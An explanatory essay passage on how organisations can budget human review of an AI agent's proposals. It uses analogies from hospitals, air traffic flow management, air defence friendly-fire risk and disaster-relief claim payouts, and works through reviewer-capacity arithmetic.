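One industry can have cases in every part of the table. A hospital can postpone most routine operations but not a resuscitation. The safe default for a single aircraft can also change within minutes. Controllers can refuse it permission to take off, but once it is in the air it has to land somewhere. This is a strong reason to limit an AI agent's work early, while refusing still does little harm.

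Air defence is the hardest case, because a crew that holds fire may let a missile through and a crew that fires may kill friendly aircrew, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. A commander can prepare with a narrow standing authorisation, for example by letting a ship's guns fire automatically only during an attack and only where no friendly aircraft should be flying. Such a rule works badly if the commander is wrong about who is in the area, but it moves that judgment to a time when somebody can check flight plans and call other units, which a crew with one minute left cannot do.

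Some disaster relief decisions can be split into smaller steps. An agency could pay flood victims the first $500 of a claim without review and hold the rest until someone has checked the claim. Some fraudulent claims would succeed, but the loss on each would be small and the agency might recover part of it. The decision to send the only rescue helicopter to a village is harder to split. Refusing an AI's suggestion leaves the helicopter idle, and accepting a bad one takes it away from people who need it more. A dispatcher should therefore review that decision immediately, even if hundreds of claims have to wait.

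Air traffic managers also make exceptions for urgent cases. SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)* lists medical flights, search and rescue missions and flights carrying heads of state for special treatment. It adds that managers may have to restrict even heads of state when many are travelling to the same meeting. Priority protects urgent cases only while reviewers have time for all of them. If 90 of the 600 proposals in an hour are urgent, the ten reviewers can examine them all and still have time for 30 others. If 240 are urgent, half will get no proper review, and the organisation will need more reviewers or standing authorisations for the most common cases.
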